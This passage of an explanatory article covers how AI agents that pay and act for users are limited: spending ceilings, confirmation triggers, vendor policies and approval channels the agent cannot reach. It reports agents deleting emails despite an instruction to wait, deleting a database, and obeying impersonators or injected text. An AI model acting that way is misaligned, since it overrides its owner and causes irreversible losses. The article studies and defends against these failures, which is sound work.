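The European Banking Federation asked the EBA whether the final amount could legitimately exceed the one the customer had authenticated, if the customer knew it might rise and the increase stayed within reasonable expectations. Its main example was online groceries, where the shop weighs the vegetables and replaces missing products after the customer has paid. The shop may do this at four in the morning, when the customer isn't there to authenticate again. The federation argued that a second check would delay or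 lose the order without making it safer, because the customer had already approved a genuine purchase.

The EBA did not accept this. If the final amount is higher than the one the customer agreed to, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment. If the amount is equal or lower, the original approval stands. Both rules also apply when the bank hasn't blocked any funds.

The federation's argument deserves some weight for AI agents, because people often use agents so that they don't have to be present. But software can easily check a payment against a maximum when the payment is made, whereas it can't check "reasonable expectations", a standard that someone applies after the money has gone. The shop can also avoid the problem by agreeing on a somewhat higher maximum at the start, without freezing the customer's money, and an agent that works overnight can do the same.

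An April 2024 draft of the EU's replacement regulation, in Better Regulation's *Payment transactions where the transaction amount is not known in advance* (2024), would extend the rule beyond cards to credit transfers and other payments between accounts. It would also require the blocked sum to be in proportion to the payment. The final text may differ.

The European Commission's regulation also addresses spending split across several payments. When a customer approves a batch of online payments, the code is tied to the total and the named payees, so the customer sees one figure for the whole batch. The exemption for small online payments ends at a running total of €100 or five payments in a row. A similar exemption for contactless payments of up to €50 each ends at €150 or five in a row.

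These counters reset only when the customer authenticates, whereas the window in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway moves forward with time. The banks' method prevents an agent from slowly spending nearly $200 every ten minutes, because waiting doesn't renew its allowance. But it also interrupts customers who make many small, legitimate payments over a month.

### Budgets in the Agent Payments Protocol

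Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies similar ideas to purchases by AI agents. It centres on the mandate, a digital record of what the user has authorised. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for one finished checkout. An open mandate records the user's constraints, such as a budget, before the agent has chosen what to buy, so the agent can complete the purchase while the user is away.

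AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several constraints that an open mandate can contain. An amount range limits each payment. Agent recurrence lets the agent use the mandate repeatedly, for example once a month and at most 12 times. A budget limits the total across those repeated uses, and the software checks it with a sum:

```
requested amount + total of earlier payments ≤ budget
```

If the limit is $100 per payment and the total budget is $1,000, the agent can make ten payments of $100. The software refuses an eleventh because it would exceed the budget, even though it is within the per-payment limit.

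In tests of AP2's reference implementation published in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues found that the budget is cumulative only if the integrator, the company that builds AP2 into its product, stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, the software compares each payment with the full budget, and two payments of $600 both pass a limit of $1,000. They don't consider this a break of the signed mandate, which records the user's limit correctly. But the user approved a limit on the total and got a limit on each payment. A buyer could test whether a product adds up payments by setting a budget of $2 and attempting two payments of $1.50.

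Integrators could also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside the definition gives it as 100.50. A fuller example on the same page uses 20000, which means $200. An integrator who read that as $20,000 would set the ceiling 100 times too high.

American Express published a comparable framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the customer approves instructions, which can include the merchant and a maximum budget, before the agent buys anything. The agent then receives a payment credential that replaces the card number, and the card issuer can compare the purchase with what the customer approved. American Express has said the framework has no live integrations yet, so nobody knows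 how well it works in practice.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Agents sometimes buy things their users don't want. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an AI agent had bought eggs its user hadn't asked it to buy. It is unclear how often this happens. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents make few consumer card purchases so far, according to payments executives, who expect strong growth.

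Several large US banks have tried to settle in advance who bears the loss. Citi changed its agreement in November 2026 so that customers who give a third-party agent access to their accounts are responsible for what it does. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that this includes mistakes and actions by hacked agents, and that Citizens and PNC have made similar changes. Customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

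According to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, Wells Fargo treats transactions by an authorised agent as the customer's own from 24 November. From December, PNC prohibits third-party agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, and JPMorgan Chase forbids customers to share their login details with outside services. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target also classifies purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer.

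Whatever a bank's terms say, federal consumer protection law may still apply to unauthorised electronic transfers, according to EURweb and Black Enterprise. It is hard to say whether a payment counts as unauthorised when the customer gave the agent access and the agent then misunderstood her. The same question will arise in the EU, where the planned rules would normally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, according to The Paypers. In joint principles covered by PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, called the allocation of liability unclear and inefficient.

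American Express has promised more protection than most card providers against incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger names it as the only provider that currently offers this cover, but ABC Money quotes the company as saying it will come "in the future". The cover would apply only to registered agents that send American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and the customer would first have to try to return the goods. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

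Disputes will therefore depend heavily on evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, the lawyers Tricia Wagner and Amy Mushahwar imagine a consumer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. It would be hard to prove that the agent exceeded its instructions. A recorded ceiling makes disputes about money much simpler, because a $200 charge clearly exceeds a $10 ceiling, but it doesn't help someone who received the wrong shoes at an acceptable price.

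Aaron Painter, the chief executive of Nametag, recommended in Kiplinger that users give an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. This simple precaution may be the most practical one until the law is clearer. If the account has no overdraft, the bank enforces a ceiling even when the agent's own software fails to track the total. The account wouldn't have limited the cost of the holiday texts if the messaging provider billed the firm at the end of the month. For services that bill later, the owner needs a prepaid balance with the provider or a ceiling that the harness checks before each message.

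## Deciding which actions need a confirmation

A spending ceiling limits what an approved action can cost, but the firm still has to decide which actions the owner must approve. Whether asking her is worthwhile depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it would do, and how likely she is to notice the error.

### What a question saves and costs

A short formula weighs the savings against the costs. It uses six quantities:

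- *p*: the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *q*: the catch rate, or the share of wrong proposals that the owner refuses
- *L*: the loss if a wrong action runs
- *c*: the cost of interrupting her
- *r*: the chance that she refuses a good action
- *G*: the cost of refusing a good action

If the harness doesn't ask, the average loss per action is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the owner stops a share *q* of the wrong actions, which saves *p* × *q* × *L*. But every question costs *c*, and she sometimes refuses an action that was fine, which adds (1 − *p*) × *r* × *G* on average. Asking pays when the saving exceeds those two costs:

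```
p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × G
```

As a hypothetical example, suppose the assistant proposes payments that would each cost the firm $5,000 if wrong, and one in 1,000 is wrong. The owner catches half of the wrong ones when asked to confirm. Each confirmation takes 20 seconds of her time, or $0.33 at $60 an hour. She also refuses one good payment in ten, and sorting out each of those refusals takes her five minutes, or $5.

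```
saved by asking: 0.001 × 0.5 × $5,000      = $2.50
cost of asking:  $0.33 + 0.999 × 0.1 × $5  ≈ $0.83
```

The harness should ask the user to confirm. If the possible loss were $500, asking would save only $0.25 but cost $0.83, so the harness should let the payment go through. The break-even loss is about $1,670.

Mistaken refusals make up $0.50 of the $0.83, more than the interruption, so a question that takes slightly longer to read could be cheaper overall if it prevents some of those refusals. The result also depends on the owner's attention, which tends to decline as she gets more questions. If she caught fewer than about 17% of the wrong payments, even the question about the $5,000 payment wouldn't be worth asking.

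When the possible loss is very large, a confirmation question may not be enough. If the owner spends five minutes making the payment herself and makes no mistakes, she avoids the whole expected loss instead of half of it. With the numbers above, paying by hand becomes cheaper than answering a question once the possible loss exceeds about $8,300. This is a reason not to give an agent some tools at all.

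*L* is the loss from a wrong action, which can differ greatly from the action's price. If the assistant pays the supplier twice, the firm may lose only the time it takes to request a refund. Sending the payroll file to a stranger is free but could do serious harm.

### Where the calculation fails

The formula treats errors as random, but an attacker chooses what to attempt. Someone who guesses that the firm asks about losses above $1,670 can try to get the assistant to pay $1,600. Wrong payments then cluster just below the threshold, where *p* is much higher than the average the owner used in the formula. A running total limits how often this can work, but it doesn't stop the first payment.

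The owner also has no good way to learn *p*. If she checks *n* payments and finds no errors, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of 3/*n* on the error rate, at 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 payments is wrong, she would need to check about 3,000 without finding an error. At ten payments a week, that takes nearly six years, and the firm will have changed models long before then.

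Developers' own tests don't fill this gap, but they show how quickly *p* can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted instructions hidden in outside content 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. If *p* fell by the same factor, the break-even loss would rise from $1,670 to about $30,000. But the test covers only attacks produced by OpenAI's automated attacker. To estimate *p*, the bookkeeping firm would also have to know how often its mail contains an attack and how often the assistant misreads an invoice.

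The firm might also count only its own losses. If the assistant sends a customer's bank details to the wrong person, the customer bears much of the harm, and a firm that leaves that harm out of *L* will ask for confirmation too rarely.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses that the firm couldn't survive. Suppose a transfer has a one in 100,000 chance of mistakenly emptying the firm's $150,000 account. Asking saves $0.75 on average and costs $0.83, so according to the formula the harness shouldn't ask. A large bank that makes millions of transfers could accept that reasoning, because its gains and losses would even out. But one bad transfer would bankrupt the firm, and it couldn't recover the loss through the savings from skipping other confirmations. Later savings also can't restore a deleted archive or undo the leak of a medical record.

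Developers therefore add fixed classes of action that always require confirmation. OpenAI did this for Operator, an early browser agent it has since retired. According to the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI sorted actions by the potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. It required human oversight and explicit confirmation for actions such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. With a fixed class, nobody has to estimate *p*, and an attacker gains nothing by choosing a smaller amount, but the owner has to answer some unnecessary questions. The formula remains useful outside those classes, where it can at least rule out questions that clearly aren't worth the owner's time.

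### Seven triggers

To apply such a policy, the harness needs conditions it can check in each tool call or in its own records. Seven conditions cover most of what could go wrong at the firm.

| Trigger | What the harness can check | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Whether the tool has a working undo | Emptying the deleted-files folder |
| Size | The amount of money or the number of recipients | A text to all 400 customers |
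| Outside effect | Whether someone beyond the firm receives or relies on the result | Accepting a supplier's quote |
| Sensitive content | Labels on files, patterns such as account numbers | The payroll spreadsheet |
| New recipient | Whether the address or account number is on the allowlist | An electrician's first bill |
| Uncertain cost | Whether the price has a known upper limit | Freight that the carrier prices on delivery |
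| Untrusted material | Whether the agent has read outside text during the task | A payment after reading an email |

Most of these conditions indicate a large *L*. A new recipient or untrusted material raises *p*, and an uncertain cost makes *L* impossible to calculate. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses a shorter list, under which an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, reduce the list to reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are hard to maintain.

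Irreversible actions are harder to identify than they seem, because an action with a stop button may still be irreversible. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* tells users of its Work agent that they can try to interrupt a running action but should consider it done if it has already reached the outside system. Whether a payment can be reversed also depends on who receives it, since a supplier will usually return a duplicate payment but a thief won't return the money.

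An agent also needs to ask for confirmation before it enters sensitive data. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate websites and desktop programs, counts typing sensitive data into a web form, or opening a web address that contains it, as transmitting the data. Asking only when the agent is about to press "submit" may be too late, because a website can record what someone types before they send the form.

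The harness can check for untrusted material without having to recognise an attack. It only has to record that the assistant opened an email or a web page earlier in the task, and then treat later actions as riskier. This trigger fires very often in a job like bookkeeping, where most tasks begin with an email.

If every trigger led to a question on its own, the assistant would ask about nearly everything. The firm could instead combine them like this:

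```
always ask about:
    a new recipient or account number
    sensitive content leaving the firm
    permanent deletion
    a cost with no known upper limit
    a tool that nobody has classified yet

ask about an outside effect if it also:
    exceeds a size limit, or
    moves money after the agent has read untrusted material

otherwise, run the action
```

The line about unclassified tools matters because someone will eventually connect a new tool and forget to write a rule for it. Huang and Zhou recommend sending any action not covered by a deny or allow rule to a person. In Wang and colleagues' survey of agent products, every public incident involved a system that permitted everything until the user restricted it. In one incident, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which they trace to a configuration that let the agent change live data during a development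 task.

### Why the agent cannot vouch for the user

A harness can ask fewer questions by skipping those about actions the user has already requested. A developer might add an argument to each tool call, such as `requested_by_user=true`, and let the harness run the call without asking when the agent sets it.

This doesn't work, because the agent fills in that argument from the same text that may have misled it. Suppose an email in the firm's mailbox contains a paragraph written as if by the owner. An agent that mistakes the paragraph for her instruction will report that she requested the payment, just as it would if she really had, so the harness can't use the argument to tell the two cases apart. Even a detailed explanation from the agent has the same defect.

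The harness can, however, look at what the owner typed. It received her message directly, before the model read anything else, and can store a copy that the agent cannot change. Under OpenAI's guide for developers, instructions that the user typed into the prompt are valid, even for a high-risk action, but pasted text, uploaded files, emails and anything on the screen don't count as permission, even if they claim to override the policy. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* applies the same principle to websites, whose instructions can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

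Even a genuine request from the owner authorises only the details it contains. "Pay the March invoice from our supplier" identifies the payee and the invoice, but the amount and the account number come from an email. If the assistant proposes paying $18,400 instead of $1,840, nothing in the owner's message justifies approving that payment.

### Six calls by the bookkeeping assistant

Suppose the assistant proposes these six calls in a week. The owner has set the size limits at $2,000 and 20 recipients.

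```
1. rename_file(old="scan_004.pdf", new="invoice_2231.pdf")
2. send_text(to="customer_117", text="Invoice 884 is due on Friday.")
3. pay_invoice(payee="supplier", invoice="2231", amount_usd=1840.00)
4. send_file(to="auditor", file="payroll_all_staff.xlsx")
5. send_text(to="all_customers", text="We are closed on Monday.")
6. update_payee(payee="supplier", account="(new number)")
```

| Call | Triggers that apply | Decision |
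|---|---|---|
| 1. Rename a scan | None | Run |
| 2. Remind one customer | Outside effect, irreversibility | Run |
| 3. Pay the supplier | Outside effect, untrusted material | Ask |
| 4. Send the payroll file | Outside effect, irreversibility, sensitive content | Ask |
| 5. Text all customers | Outside effect, irreversibility, size, uncertain cost | Ask once, with a ceiling |
| 6. Change the supplier's account | New recipient, untrusted material | Ask |

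The agent sends the reminder in call 2 without asking for confirmation, even though nobody can unsend a text. If a mistaken reminder costs the firm $10 in goodwill, asking first would save half a cent on average. The same mistake sent to 400 customers would cost $4,000, so asking before call 5 would save an average of $2.00.

The $1,840 payment is close to the break-even point. If the firm would lose the full amount, asking saves $0.92 and costs $0.83. If the supplier would refund most of it, asking costs more than it saves. But the assistant took the amount from an email, which makes an error more likely than the average *p* implies, and that is enough to justify asking.

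Call 6 changes the account that receives every later payment to the supplier. It moves no money, so a rule that covered only payments would miss it. The owner would see a familiar name on each later confirmation, so she has the best chance of catching a fraud when the account number changes, especially if she phones the supplier on a number she already has.

These triggers would still miss report.csv, the file of raw invoice rows addressed to the auditor, because one file is below any size limit and a new file with a plain name carries no label. To catch it, the harness would need a history of the file, like the one Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps.

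### What sets off a question in existing products

Wang and colleagues found run-time approval in 15 of 21 systems by reviewing official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the material and agreed on the categories. One of them then classified the rest, with spot checks from the other. The other six systems may have safeguards that their makers don't disclose.

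The conditions that lead to a question vary a good deal:

| What leads to a question | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|
| Any action, by default | Claude Code's default mode, Gemini CLI's restricted mode |
| Leaving a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may act freely | OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode |
| An estimate of high risk | Cursor |
| A match with a list of dangerous commands | Claude Code's blocklist |
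| A rule written by the user | Claude Code, Copilot CLI |
| Low confidence on the agent's part | Microsoft Agent Framework |

Most of the systems named here are coding agents, which limits what the firm can learn from them. A coding agent can do hours of useful work inside a sandbox, where a mistake affects only a copy of the code, and ask for confirmation before acting outside it. A bookkeeping assistant's most useful actions reach a bank, a customer or the auditor, so the same rule would require confirmation for nearly all of them.

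Microsoft's option, in which an agent passes a decision to a person when it is unsure, can catch some honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of an invoice. Its weakness is different: a successful injection gives the agent a clear instruction to follow, so the agent has no reason to be unsure. It is therefore sensible to add low confidence to the other reasons for asking, but not to skip a confirmation because the agent is confident.

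### The companies' written policies

OpenAI's guide for developers contains the most detailed of these policies, which sorts actions into three levels. The user must take over for the last step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before many other actions, including financial transactions, messages to third parties, deletions, changes to sharing settings, installing new software and medical-care actions. For a third group, such as logging in to a site the user named and uploading or renaming files, permission in the original prompt is enough, but the agent should ask if that permission is missing or unclear.

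Anthropic is stricter about some of the same actions in its Chrome browser agent. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that need explicit permission whatever mode the user has chosen, and others that the agent may not take at all.

| Action | OpenAI's guide for developers | Anthropic's agent for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Ask | Forbid |
| Permanently deleting data | Ask | Forbid |
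| Changing permission settings | Ask | Ask |
| Entering sensitive data on a website | Ask, unless the user approved that specific use | Ask, but forbid card and ID data |

Either company could be right about purchases. A ban makes sense when the possible loss is large and the developer doubts that users will catch bad proposals, but it makes the agent useless for shopping. As its product developed, OpenAI seems to have moved from banning purchases to asking users to confirm them. In an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent stopped if a website required a payment. A later version lists payments among the actions for which ChatGPT is designed to request confirmation.

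The later version also separates access to a website from approval of an action, so a user who has permanently allowed a site may still have to review an important action there. The bookkeeping firm needs the same separation between its allowlist and its confirmation questions. OpenAI recommends that developers both keep a list of permitted sites and actions and have a person approve purchases and anything hard to reverse.

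The policies also differ on how much a user can approve in advance. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that starts with a plan. The user checks that Gemini has understood the request and the relevant personal information, starts the task, and later confirms any sensitive steps. Google warns that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with them, so the user may accept disclosures to recipients that nobody has yet named. OpenAI advises developers to combine risky actions in one question only when the actions are imminent and well defined, and to leave out unclear future steps.

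Anthropic's approach is between these. According to the *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the agent can act independently within a plan once the user approves it, but still checks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. In the side panel of Cowork, another Anthropic product, there is no plan and the agent asks before each action.

OpenAI's documents are not fully consistent about when sharing sensitive data needs a confirmation. Under its developer guide, earlier permission is enough if the user approved the specific use. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the site tools require a new confirmation immediately before the data is sent, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The app's rule is safer when the agent reads a web page between the request and the disclosure, because a prompt injection on that page could change what the agent sends.

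Users can switch off many of these questions. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI says the latter carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Some users can also choose "Always allow" when a question appears, but OpenAI doesn't offer this choice to members of managed workspaces or for actions that require additional safety review. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without asking.

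Industry guidance is much less specific. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, doesn't specify which amounts or classes of action require confirmation. It notes that when many agents work in parallel and influence one another, people can't practically review every output. A firm with one bookkeeping assistant can confirm each payment, but a company with hundreds of agents would have to rely more on limits that software enforces.

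### Who applies the policy

OpenAI used to train a single confirmation policy into its models for computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company now trains the model to follow a policy supplied as text. One part comes from OpenAI and covers high-risk actions, and developers can adjust the other. OpenAI can correct the text quickly when it finds a problem, and developers can make the agent ask for confirmation more or less often. The company also tests for unnecessary confirmations, which it counts as a fault.

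This is a practical improvement, but the model still decides when the policy requires confirmation. A model that has misread an invoice may also misjudge whether paying it is risky, and an injected instruction could mislead it into treating the payment as already approved. For site tools, OpenAI adds a review of each call before it runs, to catch unauthorised sharing and actions that don't match the request. A developer who writes the harness can also attach the "always ask" rules to the tools themselves, so that a payment call waits for the owner's answer even if the model would not have asked for it.

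## Asking through a channel the agent cannot reach

In February 2026, an AI agent trashed or archived hundreds of Summer Yue's emails, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

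Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing older text with a summary. Yue said her instruction disappeared in that step. She sent the agent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and ended its processes.

The press accounts all rely on Yue's posts and screenshots but differ slightly. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports in one place that the agent deleted all her emails and in another that it trashed or archived hundreds, which is the figure in the agent's own message. The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and may have missed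 something. The agent later wrote that it remembered her rule and had violated it, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

Whatever the cause, the only safeguard against the deletions was text that the model read. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that her rule was part of the main chat, where compaction was likely to blur it eventually. The agent then copied the rule into a memory file that survives compaction. The rule is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. An ask rule in the harness would have held every deletion until Yue answered, even if the summary had left out everything she wrote.

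Her commands to stop had the same weakness, because the model received them as more text. Readers told her that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop", but someone watching their inbox disappear may well type something else. A stop button, like a confirmation, should therefore work outside the model.

### The agent's reach

Before developers can put a question outside the agent's control, they have to work out what the agent controls. Kodathala and colleagues call this the agent's reach. It includes:

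- the model's context, which is the text it is currently working from
- every tool it can call and every result it reads
- every chat or other channel it can read or write to
- the computer it runs on, which they call its host
- any password or key stored on that computer

A confirmation channel should prevent an attacker who controls the agent and everything it can reach from producing an approval. The channel fails if the attacker can read an approval, forge one, or answer in the user's place. Each approval must also apply only to the exact action the user approved.

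The bookkeeping assistant reads the firm's mailbox, so several familiar methods fail the test. If the harness emails the owner a link to click, the assistant can open it. The assistant can also read a one-time code sent to the same mailbox. A text message fails too if the owner's reply goes to the account the assistant uses to text customers. An approval app on her phone passes, as long as the assistant can't operate the phone or register a phone of its own.

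The location of the evidence matters, not its type. If the secret behind a code generator is on the agent's computer, the agent can generate the codes too, even though a bank might accept the generator as proof that the customer has their own device.

Kodathala and colleagues assume that an attacker may take over the whole host, so they count the harness as part of the agent. They audited ten runtimes, the software kits that developers use to run agents. Nine have an approval step, and all nine failed the test of independence, though the audit involved no attacks. Most failed by definition because their approval code runs inside the agent's own process. The researchers judged OpenClaw from its code without running it.

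Whether such a strict definition is necessary depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run any command on its computer may be able to change the harness, so its approval step should run elsewhere. The bookkeeping assistant can only call a few fixed functions, such as paying an invoice or sending a file, none of which can edit the harness. For that assistant, a harness on the same machine is a reasonable barrier against a misled model, though not against someone who has broken into the machine.

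### When the wrong person answers

An agent that asks for confirmation can still get it from the wrong person. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks testing and trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, and almost no restrictions on their tools.

In one case, the agent asked for approval before taking a drastic step, but nobody asked its owner. A researcher who wasn't the owner wanted the agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It asked the researcher to confirm twice, and she approved both times. The owner later had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

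In another case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent identifier had not changed and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

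In the third case, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly treated it as a trick, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was still him. An impostor who controlled the account would also have said yes. The agents rejected every other form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain their trust.

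These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such failures occur. Several researchers tried the impersonation and failed before one of them succeeded. The agents in the first two cases ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that newer models have surpassed. But even a more capable model can't reliably tell who is typing from a name and a writing style. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent account identifier, which would help on Discord, though they point out that other services may have no equivalent. For a confirmation, the harness can check the identifier in ordinary code, without relying on the model's judgement.

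### Four ways to ask about one payment

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant proposes paying the supplier $1,840 and the firm's policy requires a confirmation. The developer could arrange it in four ways.

Asking the user to confirm in chat can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but the model still writes the question and interprets the answer. If several people share the chat, any of them could answer.

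The harness can stop the payment and send the owner a separate prompt, worded by the assistant, in an approval app. The assistant then can't make the payment without an answer, which is the protection Yue lacked. But it could describe a payment to a stranger as "the March invoice from our supplier", and the owner would have no way to tell.

With a trusted prompt on the assistant's computer, the harness writes the question using the payee and amount from the tool call, so a false description from the assistant no longer changes what the owner sees. She clicks "approve" in a window. However, malicious software on that computer, or an agent that controls the mouse, could change the window or click the button.

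The fourth arrangement moves the decision to a phone with a passkey. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The phone keeps the private key and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures but can't create new ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' version, the confirmation works as follows:

1. The assistant sends the payment call to a gateway, a checking program on a separate computer.
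2. The gateway stores the call and gives the assistant only a reference number.
3. The owner opens the approval page on her phone, which shows the payee and amount from the stored call.
4. She approves with her fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs a one-time message from the gateway.
5. The gateway checks the signature against her public key.
6. When the assistant presents the reference number again, the gateway runs the stored call.

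| Arrangement | Who writes the question | Who can answer | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in chat | The agent | Anyone who can write in the chat | Honest misunderstandings |
| Separate prompt worded by the agent | The agent | The owner | Actions taken without any approval |
| Trusted prompt on the same machine | The harness | The owner, or whoever controls the machine | Also a false description by the agent |
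| Trusted prompt on a phone with a passkey | The gateway | Whoever can unlock the owner's phone | Also a takeover of the agent's machine |

A passkey doesn't prove that the owner understood the payment. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais) explains that a touch shows only that someone interacted with the device. A PIN or fingerprint adds evidence that it was the enrolled user. Neither shows what that person agreed to, because the phone signs the message without displaying its contents. The owner relies on the gateway's page to show the right payment. Even if the page describes the payment accurately, she can still approve a harmful one.

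### What the phone added in tests

Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval designs, including the four above, into one gateway to find out what each safeguard contributes. They wrote 28 scenarios in which a fully compromised agent tries to get a harmful action past the approver. They also replayed 609 combinations of ordinary tasks and injected instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark.

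No people took part. Five simulated approvers stood in for the user:

- One compares every detail of the prompt with the expected action.
- Another reads only the prominent fields and misses differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.
- A careless approver says yes without reading 30% of the time.
- A tired one approves more readily as the prompts add up.
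- The last believes the agent's own description whenever the prompt includes it.

In a separate experiment, 15 language models from nine companies judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The experiment varied the prompt's contents but not the device that displayed it, so it provides no evidence about the value of displaying the prompt on a phone.

Asking on the phone instead of through a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded equally often with both designs in 137 of the 140 combinations of 28 scenarios and five approvers. The two designs also matched in every AgentDojo comparison.

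In the three remaining cells, the agent tried to use an earlier approval for a new recipient. The results differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option. That option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for the approver who reads the prominent fields, but raised it from 30% to 70% for the careless approver. It would presumably have had the same effect on a laptop.

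This negative result is weak evidence about phones in real use, since none of the tests compromised the host's display. An attacker who controls the agent but not the display gains nothing when the question appears on the same machine, so moving the question to a phone could not prevent any more attacks. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this and base the phone's benefit on their security model rather than their measurements. The simulated approvers also behave the same on every screen, so the tests can't show whether real people would read more carefully because they have to pick up a phone or less carefully because its screen is small.

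Kodathala and colleagues think the second device is worth the trouble when someone might compromise the agent's host, or when the user may later have to prove what they approved. Because anyone can check a passkey signature with the public key, the owner could show her bank that her phone had approved $1,840 and not $18,400. If she had approved the payment with a click on the agent's machine, the only evidence would be the harness's own log.

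The value of phone confirmation for the bookkeeping firm also depends on where the assistant runs. If it runs on a vendor's servers, the owner's laptop is outside the agent's host, so a prompt on the laptop gives much of the same separation. If the assistant runs on her laptop or operates the browser on it, she needs the phone.

Suppose, again hypothetically, that using the phone adds ten seconds to each confirmation and the owner answers ten a week. That adds roughly 100 seconds a week, which suggests that even a small benefit would justify using the phone.

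```
extra time per year: 10 seconds × 520 = 5,200 seconds ≈ 87 minutes
cost at $60 an hour: about $87
break-even risk:     $87 / $5,000 ≈ 1.7% per year
```

If a takeover of the laptop would cost the firm $5,000 and the phone would prevent it, the phone pays for itself once the chance of a takeover exceeds about 1.7% a year. If the attacker could empty the firm's $150,000 account, a yearly chance of one in 1,700 would be enough. The firm would also have to keep the gateway and the banking credentials off the laptop, because an attacker who finds the credentials there can make payments without anyone's confirmation.

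### Enrolling the phone and replacing it

The gateway must correctly identify the owner's phone, because later approvals depend on it. If the owner has no passkey yet and the gateway accepts the first one anyone registers, a compromised agent could register its own and approve its own payments. Kodathala and colleagues found this attack in a formal model of their design when they dropped the assumption that only the device's holder can register the first passkey.

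The gateway requires a one-time link, which reaches the user through a channel the assistant can't access. The firm shouldn't use the office mailbox for this, since the assistant reads it. The vendor could show the link as a code on a screen during setup, before anyone connects the assistant to the firm's accounts.

The owner will eventually lose or replace the phone. If the app then offers to email her a recovery link, anyone who can read her email can take over her approvals without the passkey. Gervais argues that a fallback route needs controls suited to the action it can approve. A simple solution is to enrol a second device at the start and keep it in a safe. If she has no second device, the vendor could require proof of identity and a delay before the new phone can approve payments.

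### How the Model Context Protocol asks

Developers can build part of this on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A program called a server provides the tools, and a client inside the AI application calls them. Elicitation is the protocol's term for a server's request for user input partway through a job, such as a choice between two accounts.

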